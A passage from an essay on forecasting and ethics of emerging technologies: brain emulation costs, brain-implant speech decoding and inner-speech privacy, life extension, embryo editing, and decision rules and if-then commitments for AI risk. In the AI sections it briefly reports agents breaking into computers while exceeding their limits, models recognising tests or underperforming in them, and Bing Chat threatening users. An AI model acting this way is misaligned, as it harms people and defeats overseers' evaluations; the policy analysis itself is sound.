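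These figures are based on present methods, which are improving quickly. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues say that, with better software, correcting reconstructions of mammalian tissue now costs about as much as imaging the tissue. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate falls from billions to perhaps half a billion dollars. Mapping a mouse brain therefore seems achievable with enough money and persistence, but mapping a human brain needs much cheaper methods.

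### Why wiring alone does not fix behaviour

In a common simplified model, neuron i has an activity level rᵢ that changes according to

τᵢ · drᵢ/dt = −rᵢ + fᵢ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + inputᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i, τᵢ is how slowly neuron i responds, and fᵢ is how it converts its input into activity. A wiring diagram shows which w's are not zero, and the number of synapses between two neurons gives some idea of how large the w between them is. The diagram does not supply τ or f, and electron microscope images give only limited information about whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron.

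Suppose neuron A receives a constant input of 1, neuron B settles at half of A's activity, and B connects back to A with a weight w. If f leaves its input unchanged, A settles where A = 1 + 0.5wA. If B excites A, with w = 1, A settles at 2. If B inhibits A, with w = −1, A settles at about 0.67. The two circuits have the same diagram, but A is three times as active when B excites it as when B inhibits it.

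Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not go where the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, a family of such chemicals, and no existing simulation includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and researchers don't yet know how much this matters.

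Wiring still narrows the possibilities a great deal. In one study of young zebrafish, a very simple model based on the wiring of a single fish's brainstem predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Models like this work best where scientists already know a lot about the circuit from other experiments, and that knowledge supplies some of what the wiring diagram leaves out.

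Inferring how cells behave, the fourth step, is therefore the bottleneck. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says in its overview that the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Researchers can take years to image a preserved brain, but they can record neurons only in a living animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, though too slowly to catch individual signals, and about 1% of a mouse's. Nobody expects to record a whole human brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future, so uploading a person would require inferring what the cells do from how they look.

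The roadmap listed this as an open question, and it remains open. A zebrafish may offer the best chance of an early answer. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they plan to publish the wiring of the same fish. Anyone will then be able to test how well the wiring predicts the activity.

### What would count as a first emulation

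Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed criteria of success. The roadmap and the reviews of *The digital sphinx* together suggest some demanding but practical ones. A model of a worm or a fly should produce most of the animal's normal behaviour without relying on software that already generates walking. Silencing a neuron in the model should change its behaviour in the same way as silencing that neuron in a real animal. A model with shuffled wiring should fail these tests.

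A model that passed these tests would emulate a typical fly. To emulate a particular fly, it would also need that fly's memories, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it. For example, one team could teach each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by coin toss. A second team would scan the brains and build the models without knowing the choices, so it couldn't tune the models to give the right answers. The probability of all ten models avoiding the right smell by luck would be 1 in 1,024. At $100 a neuron, mapping the ten brains would cost about $140 million.

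The report's overview says that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. A test like this could show whether that forecast comes true. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away". One of the report's five authors works there, so this is not an independent estimate, and nobody has derived it from a measured trend in the hardest step. (Chalmers, who used emulation as a premise, allowed centuries.)

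Earlier projects give reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which had about €1 billion over ten years, later took up related goals. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Twenty years after Blue Brain began, the largest dense map of a mouse's brain covered 0.2% of the brain.

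## What became of the enhancements doubted in 2007

A brain interface reads signals from a few hundred points in a living brain and doesn't have to reproduce the brain, as an emulation does. This is a far less demanding task, so brain interfaces have had a better chance of eventually doing what was predicted.

In 2007, Nordmann listed several conditionals that he thought people were treating as forecasts. If machines could read minds, people would need new privacy protection. If molecular manufacturing arrived within 20 to 50 years, they would have to prepare for global abundance. His list also included the argument about ageing and murder. Two others were more modest. One was that cheap tests would reveal diseases nobody can treat. Genetic tests now do this, without much help from nanotechnology. The other was that criminal law would have to hold machines responsible. AI agents now exceed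 their authority, but the companies that run them are still held responsible.

### Two points and a curve

The forecast with the clearest date, from workshop minutes that Nordmann quoted, was that brain interfaces might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. If the gains between 2002 and 2006 had continued, the speed in 2020 would have been 173 bits a minute with linear growth or about 1.4 million bits a minute with exponential growth.

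*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second, or 2,340 a minute. The researchers multiplied the information in a syllable by the number of syllables spoken a second, and the result was nearly the same for all 17 languages they studied (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). The straight line therefore falls short of the rate of speech by a factor of about 14, and the exponential curve exceeds it by a factor of about 600.

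(The units don't quite match. The minutes count eight bits for every letter, whereas Coupé and colleagues count how hard the next syllable is to guess. At 160 words a minute and five characters a word, speech comes to 6,400 bits a minute in the workshop's unit. It makes little difference here. In either unit, the exponential curve passes speech well before 2020, and the straight line doesn't get there until 2248 or 2675.)

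Neither curve correctly predicted the speed reached by 2020. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, paralysed people with implants reached about 39 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor, and later 90 by imagining writing with a pen. The handwriting result came out in 2021, so the figure for 2020 is 39 characters, or 312 bits, a minute. That is nearly twice the straight line's value and less than a four-thousandth of the exponential's. Since 2006, speed had doubled about every five years, instead of every eleven months as on the exponential curve.

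### Decoding attempted speech

The next big gain came from decoding speech sounds instead of letters. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control muscles, can leave people unable to speak intelligibly while their brains still send the commands for speech. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, recorded those commands in a woman with ALS through electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the face and mouth. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated the probability that she was attempting each English speech sound. A language model then used those estimates, and the way English words usually follow one another, to find the most probable sentence.

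She reached 62 words a minute, compared with 18 for the handwriting system. Her system got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 9.1% wrong with a vocabulary of 50.

Other trials made different trade-offs between speed, vocabulary and accuracy. The review *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes an early system with a 50-word vocabulary and an error rate of 25.6%. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022), a participant spelled words by silently attempting to say code words for the letters. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports the fastest result, a median of 78 words a minute with a quarter of the words wrong. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes the most accurate system with a large vocabulary, and *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum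 Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025) extends the method to Mandarin.

Two trials reported in 2026 also decoded attempted body movements. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), participants typed by attempting finger movements, after as few as 30 practice sentences. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes an on-screen figure that shows the user's attempted gestures while their attempted words appear as text. Hindustan Times' *A new device lets severely paralysed patients communicate more effectively* puts its accuracy at about two-thirds.

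| Trial | People | Vocabulary | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, attempted words | 1 | 50 words | At most 18 words a minute | 25.6% of words |
| 2022, silent spelling | 1 | 1,152 words | 29.4 characters a minute | 6.1% of characters |
| 2023, attempted speech | 1 | 125,000 words | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words |
| 2023, speech with a talking avatar | 1 | 1,024 words | 78 words a minute | 25% of words |
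| 2024, attempted speech | 1 | 125,000 words | About 32 words a minute | 9.8% of words at first, later 2.5% |
| 2025, Mandarin | 1 | 394 syllables | 49.7 characters a minute | 26.9% of characters |
| 2026, typing | 2 | Whatever the user spells | Up to 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words |
| 2026, speech with gestures | 2 | 10 phrases, 10 gestures | – | About a third |
| 2026, home use | 1 | 125,000 words | 56 words a minute on average | Under 1% of words in controlled tests |

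The home trial is the most impressive, because the device had to work without researchers in the room. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, was also the participant in the 2024 trial. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that his caregivers learned to set the system up, and that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. He rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and was able to correct another 13%. UC Davis Health (2026) says he rated 92% as accurate or mostly correct, which is apparently the sum of those two figures.

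These trials involve very few people, some of whom volunteered for more than one trial. Several participants could still do part of what the device restores. The fastest typist was paralysed by a spinal injury but could speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The Mandarin system used the sound of the participant's voice to detect when she started talking.

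Willett and colleagues also extrapolated from their own data, in which doubling the number of electrodes multiplied the error rate by 0.57. They had 128 electrodes in the area that mattered, so 256 should have reduced errors from 23.8% to about 13.6%. The 2024 trial used 256 electrodes and did better than that from early on, because its language models and training methods had improved too. The extrapolation was too pessimistic even though it covered only one doubling of one component, whereas the minutes had projected a trend over fourteen years and several changes of method.

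### Does restored speech count against Nordmann?

The enhancements doubted in 2007 have mostly not arrived. Their critic called the spelling devices "impressive therapeutic progress" but objected to treating them as a step towards enhanced people. Harrell regained something he had lost, and at 56 words a minute he takes nearly three times as long to say anything as someone speaking at 160.

Nordmann also predicted in a footnote that data gloves and similar devices would reach the market "long before anyone could even contemplate the acquisition of a somehow useful brain implant", and concluded that invasive enhancement looked economically doomed. He knew that thousands of people already had useful deep-brain stimulators, so he must have meant implants that healthy people would want. He has been right about those so far. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a four-hour operation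 to fit the Connexus, a fully implanted speech device, and an expected price of $150,000 to $250,000. A healthy person would communicate more slowly with the device than by speaking.

He was less reliable on what paralysed people would gain. He argued that no trend led from spelling by concentration to "a speech-like communication of thought". This was true of the spelling devices, but it didn't rule out other methods, and researchers got close to speech by decoding commands to the mouth instead. A reader in 2007 could easily have inferred from his argument that fast communication was far off.

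Companies still do what he complained about. Paradromics, which makes the Connexus, says its platform is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities". In September 2026, after one woman had used the device to talk, the company's chief executive said it was also building "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI". The trial, which plans to recruit up to ten people, tests whether the implant is safe and restores communication, so it offers no evidence about what a healthy person could do with one.

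### Inner speech

Trying to speak tires people with weak muscles, so researchers have also tried to decode words that people only imagine saying. This work is closer to the mind-reading that Nordmann thought it premature to regulate.

In 2023, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* described it as likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions. If so, an implant placed there would pick up little that its user meant to keep private. But in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that imagined words produced much the same patterns there as attempted words, only weaker, in four participants. Three of them then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The computer got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a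 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the three tried.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and reproduce it with a joystick. While she was remembering it, the researchers could partly decode the sequence from a speech area of her brain. They could not do this when she had to remember a drawing made of three lines, although drawing it required similar hand movements. She had probably remembered the arrows by saying "up, right, up" to herself. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

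Free thought was much harder to decode. The implant decoded more words when participants thought about, say, a favourite film quotation than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. This supports part of Nordmann's objection. The implant picks up words that a person silently pronounces, so it may have nothing to decode when she hasn't put a thought into words.

Privacy is still at risk, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode some inner speech. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but has not been tested in live use. They also had one participant unlock the system by imagining a keyword, and the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one mistake in 80 tries. Harrell produced about 260 sentences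 a day, so at that error rate he would have had about three mistakes a day if he had unlocked the system for every sentence. Some of these would be failures to unlock, which would be a nuisance but would not expose his inner speech.

### Rules for neural data

Some governments already protect brain data, though no one can yet read thoughts. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws.

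Much of the pressure for these laws came from headsets that companies were already selling, which record faint signals through the scalp, so one could only partly credit the laws to the lawyers who met in Germany in 2006 to discuss the privacy of thoughts. Nordmann would have had no objection to regulating such headsets. Moor and Weckert's cautious version of the worry has lasted better than the bold one. They said that reading someone's thoughts might be difficult, but that detecting signs of anger or sexual arousal might be rather easy. They also suggested that someone could tap a brain without its owner knowing, but this has not come true of implants that take a surgeon four hours to fit.

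The discussion of mental privacy influenced research. Kunz and colleagues cite the concerns of researchers and potential users, and they tested safeguards while the devices were still in trials with a handful of people. If everyone had waited for a patient to complain, the first commercial implants might have lacked them. That is a good result for early ethical debate, though the discussion they cite was far more about speech implants already under development than about the machines imagined in 2006.

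### Longer lives

The forecast Nordmann found in a 2006 *Guardian* article was that life expectancy would reach 110 and brain implants would become routine within thirty years. British life expectancy was about 79 at the time, so reaching 110 by 2036 required a gain of roughly one year every year. It rose by about two years in total over the first twenty years, and ten years remain.

*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) covers the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed over that period, especially after 2010. Olshansky and colleagues concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing markedly.

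De Grey and other advocates hope to satisfy that last condition, so the study doesn't refute them, but it shows that they can't count on existing medicine to do it. Nordmann made a similar distinction when he said that public health had extended life expectancy without changing the human life span.

The best-known attempt to do more is cellular reprogramming, which returns old cells to a younger state by switching on certain genes for a limited time. In January 2026, Life Biosciences announced that American regulators had cleared a first human trial, in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial mainly tests safety. Even if it succeeds, the result will be a treatment for failing sight, and researchers will still have to show that reprogramming can safely slow ageing in a whole person.

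### Edited embryos

Heritable gene editing is the strongest case for starting an ethical debate early. In 1997, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention prohibited genetic changes intended to pass to a person's descendants, fifteen years before researchers described CRISPR, the tool that made precise editing cheap. Heritable editing was not one of Nordmann's examples, although he cites the book in which Habermas discusses the genetic design of children.

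In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The embryos were not ill, so the edit was closer to enhancement than to therapy. Perhaps it was closer still to a vaccination that the girls could pass on.

Two decades of debate did not stop him. China had not signed the convention, and he went ahead even though the organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to try. But because of the debate, scientists already had a standard by which to condemn the experiment, and few defended it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Nobody knows how many others would have tried without that standard.

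The convention's drafters also had better grounds for their "if" than nanoethicists had for theirs. Biologists had been making heritable changes in mice since the early 1980s, so it was reasonable to expect that they could eventually do the same in people. This debate would therefore have met Nordmann's demand for evidence.

### Molecular manufacturing

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted people to prepare for molecular factories within 20 to 50 years. Counted from 2007, that range is 2027 to 2057, so the forecast has not failed yet.

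Chemists have made some progress on the parts of a molecular assembler. Three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, and in 2017 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a molecule they could program to make any one of four products. The molecule works in solution, and chemists have to add the right reagents in the right order. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself.

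Early debate seems to have achieved little here. The advice about abundance has not been applied, because the factories it assumed do not exist. Regulators now routinely address the safety of ordinary nanoparticles, which Nordmann thought deserved the attention.

| Prediction | State in 2007 | State in 2026 | Did early ethical debate prove useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain interfaces as fast as speech by 2020 | About five letters a minute | 56 to 78 words a minute, a third to a half of normal speech | Hardly; the current questions are about cost and access |
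| Machines that read thoughts | Nobody had decoded even vowels from an implant, which came in 2009 | Imagined words with many errors, and no free thought | Yes, once it dealt with real implants: researchers tested safeguards early |
| Life expectancy of 110 by 2036, or no limit at all | No treatment that slowed human ageing | Still none; regulators have cleared a first reprogramming trial, in the eye | Not so far |
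| Heritable gene editing (not Nordmann's example) | Routine in mice, with no precise and cheap tool for embryos | Children born from edited embryos | Yes, as a standard for judging the first case, though it did not prevent it |
| Molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years | Designs and disputed calculations | Simple molecular machines, no factory | No |

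## When an uncertain future justifies action now

European governments agreed to ban heritable gene editing before anyone could do it in people, but they gave up little by doing so. People who want to act early on other technologies have to show that the danger is large and likely enough to justify the drawbacks of acting early.

### Large stakes and low probabilities

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks the editors of *Nature* overlooked this principle when they dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering.

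His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had foreseen that cold weather could make them fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials were appalled, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

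Price infers that the two sides of the AI debate carry unequal burdens of proof. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go to avoid punishing innocent ones. Price thinks the danger from AI is like a suspected heart attack, so anyone who wants to set it aside needs a very strong case.

He is right about keeping the danger under review. But emergency doctors test patients with doubtful chest pain without operating on all of them. Banning a technology takes something away from people on suspicion, so it should require stronger evidence than a review does. The evidence needed to justify action should therefore depend on the proposed measure as well as the danger.

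A little algebra makes this clearer. Let p be the probability of the disaster if nobody prepares, L the loss, C the cost of preparing, and r the share of the risk that preparation removes. On average, preparing pays if

p · r · L > C, or p > C / (r · L)

Suppose preparation costs 1, the loss would be 10,000, and preparation cuts the risk by a tenth. The threshold is then 1 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 500 should prepare, but someone who puts it at 1 in 5,000 should not. A loss ten times as large lowers the threshold tenfold, as Price's principle implies, but a measure that costs ten times as much, or works a tenth as well, raises it tenfold.

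Müller draws a more modest conclusion than Price. He thinks people are justified in discussing the singularity even if they consider it very improbable, because they may be wrong. Discussion is cheap, so its threshold is low. (The distraction argument amounts to a claim that discussion costs more than it seems to.)

### Opposite possibilities

Preparation can bring dangers of its own. Suppose that in the same example it adds a 0.01% chance of an equal loss. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 10,000, or 1, which is as much as the preparation costs, so the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If q is the added chance, preparing pays if

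p > C / (r · L) + q / r

Larger stakes reduce the first term but don't change the second. If the loss rises from 10,000 to a million, the first term falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, while the second stays at 0.1%. The threshold for action therefore never drops below q / r, however large the loss.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that condemns an action only because it might lead to disaster. We can usually counter such an argument with an opposite possibility. Continuing AI research might produce a machine that kills everyone, but stopping it might deprive people of a machine that would have prevented a deadly pandemic. If we know only that both are possible, we can't tell whether p exceeds q / r. The size of the stakes doesn't help, because they are equally large on both sides.

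Answering this objection requires evidence that favours one possibility over the other. Delaying *Challenger* might also have led to some disaster, but nobody could say how, whereas the engineers could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it. The evidence about AI is more mixed. Agents have already broken into computers to reach objectives people gave them, so there is some evidence that an AI could cause harm by ignoring its limits, though those break-ins were a long way from extinction. But there is also some evidence that a less careful rival could overtake a careful company that stops, since several companies are closely matched. Both p and q therefore need estimates. For a measure such as letting outsiders test a model, q is probably much smaller.

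### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses could dominate every choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then promises a thousand trillion times the wallet's value. The expected payoff is now a thousand times what the wallet is worth, so if Pascal goes by expected value, he has to hand it over.

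Price admits that his principle might seem to prohibit almost anything if someone claims it could cause a big enough catastrophe. He replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and experts put it at about 3%, both above the 0.2% threshold in the example.

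This is a good reply about p, but a decision depends on p × r, the chance that the measure makes the difference. For a single donation or research paper, that chance may be one in a billion. If the loss is the eight billion people now alive, such a donation saves eight lives on average, which can reasonably be compared with what other charities achieve. If the loss also includes the 10²⁹ or more people who might one day live in other galaxies, the same donation outweighs anything else the donor could do, and the Pascal's mugging objection applies again.

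Decision theorists have proposed several solutions, including ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, limiting how much any outcome can count, and insisting that a promise becomes less credible at least as fast as it grows. Each has problems. For example, a government that ignored every danger below one in 100,000 would ignore a thousand separate dangers of one in 200,000 each, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.5%.

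We can still check whether an argument depends on the paradox by counting only people now alive and seeing if the conclusion holds. The case for a modest precaution against extinction usually does hold, because even at the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk, the expected loss is about 30 million lives.

### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that these probabilities are guesses. Price replies that the situation differs from *Challenger* only in degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either. He says that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with experts' rough judgments.

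He makes the difference sound smaller than it is. Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued for a delay, and his colleagues had designed the seals and had data about them, while nobody has data about a superintelligence. But it is easier to judge whether a risk exceeds a threshold than to estimate it precisely. A minister considering a precaution with a threshold of 0.2% only needs to know that the risk is at least 0.2%, not whether it is 0.4% or 10%. If she can't tell, she can look for a cheaper measure, which has a lower threshold, or pay for research that would narrow the range.

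### Acting before the evidence is in

The minister can also wait, but waiting creates a dilemma that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are cheap to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

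Suppose safeguards work perfectly whenever they are adopted, but cost 1 unit today and 10 once businesses depend on the technology. If a warning is sure to come in time, we can wait and spend the 10 only if the danger proves real, so waiting is better unless the danger is more than 10% likely. But if there is a one in ten chance that the warning comes too late to prevent a loss of 10,000, acting today is better once the danger is more than about 0.1% likely. In this example, the chance of a late warning matters much more than the rising cost of safeguards.

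The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The pace of AI development makes the dilemma worse, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years. Developers also know things about their systems that they don't disclose, and models have become more likely to recognise when they're being tested, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

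Governments have already acted too early in some cases. Some rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

In the United States, the argument was about how much evidence a law needs. Governor Newsom said in his veto of California's bill on catastrophic AI risk that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues wrote in a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

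Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure also get less study than harms that are easy to measure. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no record beforehand. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without exploding before the flight that destroyed it.

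They also compare calls for more evidence with the methods of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and print three unlabelled quotations about tobacco, climate and AI to show how alike they sound. The similarity is a reason to ask who is calling for more evidence and why. They report that five of the 2024 essay's authors had undisclosed ties to companies. But a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the claim is true, just as a locksmith's interest in selling locks doesn't settle whether burglary is a risk.

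Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A food law that bans an ingredient is substantive, while one that requires nutrition labels regulates the process. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registering the largest models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute to study AI.

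Companies object that process rules are a burden and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people to adopt them. This answer is strong for registration, which requires little more than paperwork, but weaker for independent risk assessments, which take time and give outsiders access to valuable secrets. A government should therefore still weigh the burdens of these assessments against what it expects to learn.

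The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The 2024 essay called for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and its critics accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing those. In 2025 the same seventeen people and three others recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers, nearly all of which is process regulation. Neither side has said exactly how much evidence would justify stopping a company from building something.

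### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified capability or danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is an AI model whose advice could give a malicious person with moderate time and money but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the model's developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions must wait until it can.

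Nordmann complained that people slide from "if" to "then". A commitment of this kind stays conditional, because nobody has to pay for the safeguards until a test shows that the capability exists. Suppose the safeguards cost 100 and the tests cost 1. Someone who thinks the capability has a 1% chance of appearing expects to pay about 2, while someone who thinks it has a 90% chance expects to pay 91 and considers the money well spent. Both can sign the same agreement while still disagreeing about how likely the capability is.

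The approach is weaker when progress is fast, because safeguards take time to build. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". It replies that one more breakthrough might bring AGI within a few months of training. A trigger would then give very little warning. In a discussion of *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which makes the same proposal, an objector asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink" and hope that everyone can stop.

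Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. The right size for the buffer depends on the pace of progress and how often developers test. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows nearly threefold in six, so a developer that tests twice a year should act when a model is about a third of the way to the dangerous level. The developer needs a larger buffer if the safeguards take months to build.

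People may also carry on after a trigger has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should behave as though they had made the promises. But nobody made them, and "what looked like deceptive behaviour" could mean anything from behaviour in a staged experiment to a real plot. People may also have learned since 2020 that some of these signs are less dangerous than they would have guessed. But if a developer decides that a sign is harmless just after its own model has shown it, it is hard to tell whether the developer has learned something or is making excuses.

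### Two cases from 2026

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and many of their promises take the if-then form. OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. If a model reaches "High", meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, the company must add safeguards and security. If it reaches "Critical", meaning it could open up unprecedented new routes, the company must halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a stricter standard.

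OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it the company's first model at the Critical level. Two days later, the company began releasing it but limited its full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

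So the trigger changed what the company did. OpenAI had been strengthening its controls for weeks, and its framework allows work to continue once the safeguards are good enough, so the two-day gap between designation and release is less suspicious than it looks. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and as of February 2026 no one else had an established way to check such a decision before a release.

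Anthropic changed the "then" part of an if-then commitment. Its earlier policy required it to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. A new version took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for a developer about to lose its lead to a rival that had made no such promise. One reason for such a clause is that a pause by one careful company has a large q, in the terms used above, if a careless one then takes over. But companies are under the most pressure to cut corners when several are nearly level. None then has a significant lead, so under this rule none would pause.

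### What makes a trigger credible

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between rival states, calls a commitment credible if adversaries believe the state making it will keep it. It describes two ways to make a commitment credible. The first is to accept losses that reveal the state's intentions or penalties that discourage it from breaking the promise. The second is to remove the option of breaking it. A company could do the first by agreeing to pay a large penalty if it released a model without the promised safeguards, and the second by giving an outside body the power to block a release.

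Companies have mostly done neither, and words alone are hard to assess. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that AI developers' tasks are often too complex for outsiders to evaluate. It suggests judging a developer's trustworthiness by something other than its explicit promises, such as whether it allows audits.

The two cases suggest more specific requirements. "Unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" leaves room for argument, so a good trigger would name a test and a score before anyone knows the result. Somebody other than the developer would run the test and try hard to get the model's best performance, since a model can do worse in a test than in use. Changes to the promise would take effect only after a delay, so a company couldn't drop the promise as soon as it applied. The promise would also bind competitors. The Carnegie Endowment paper says that voluntary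 commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and the approach will eventually require regulation and probably international agreement.

All this takes time to develop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends developing safety rules the way AI companies develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them. This fits Collingridge's advice if the early rules are easy to change, but companies could then weaken them just as easily.

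### Measures that need no forecast

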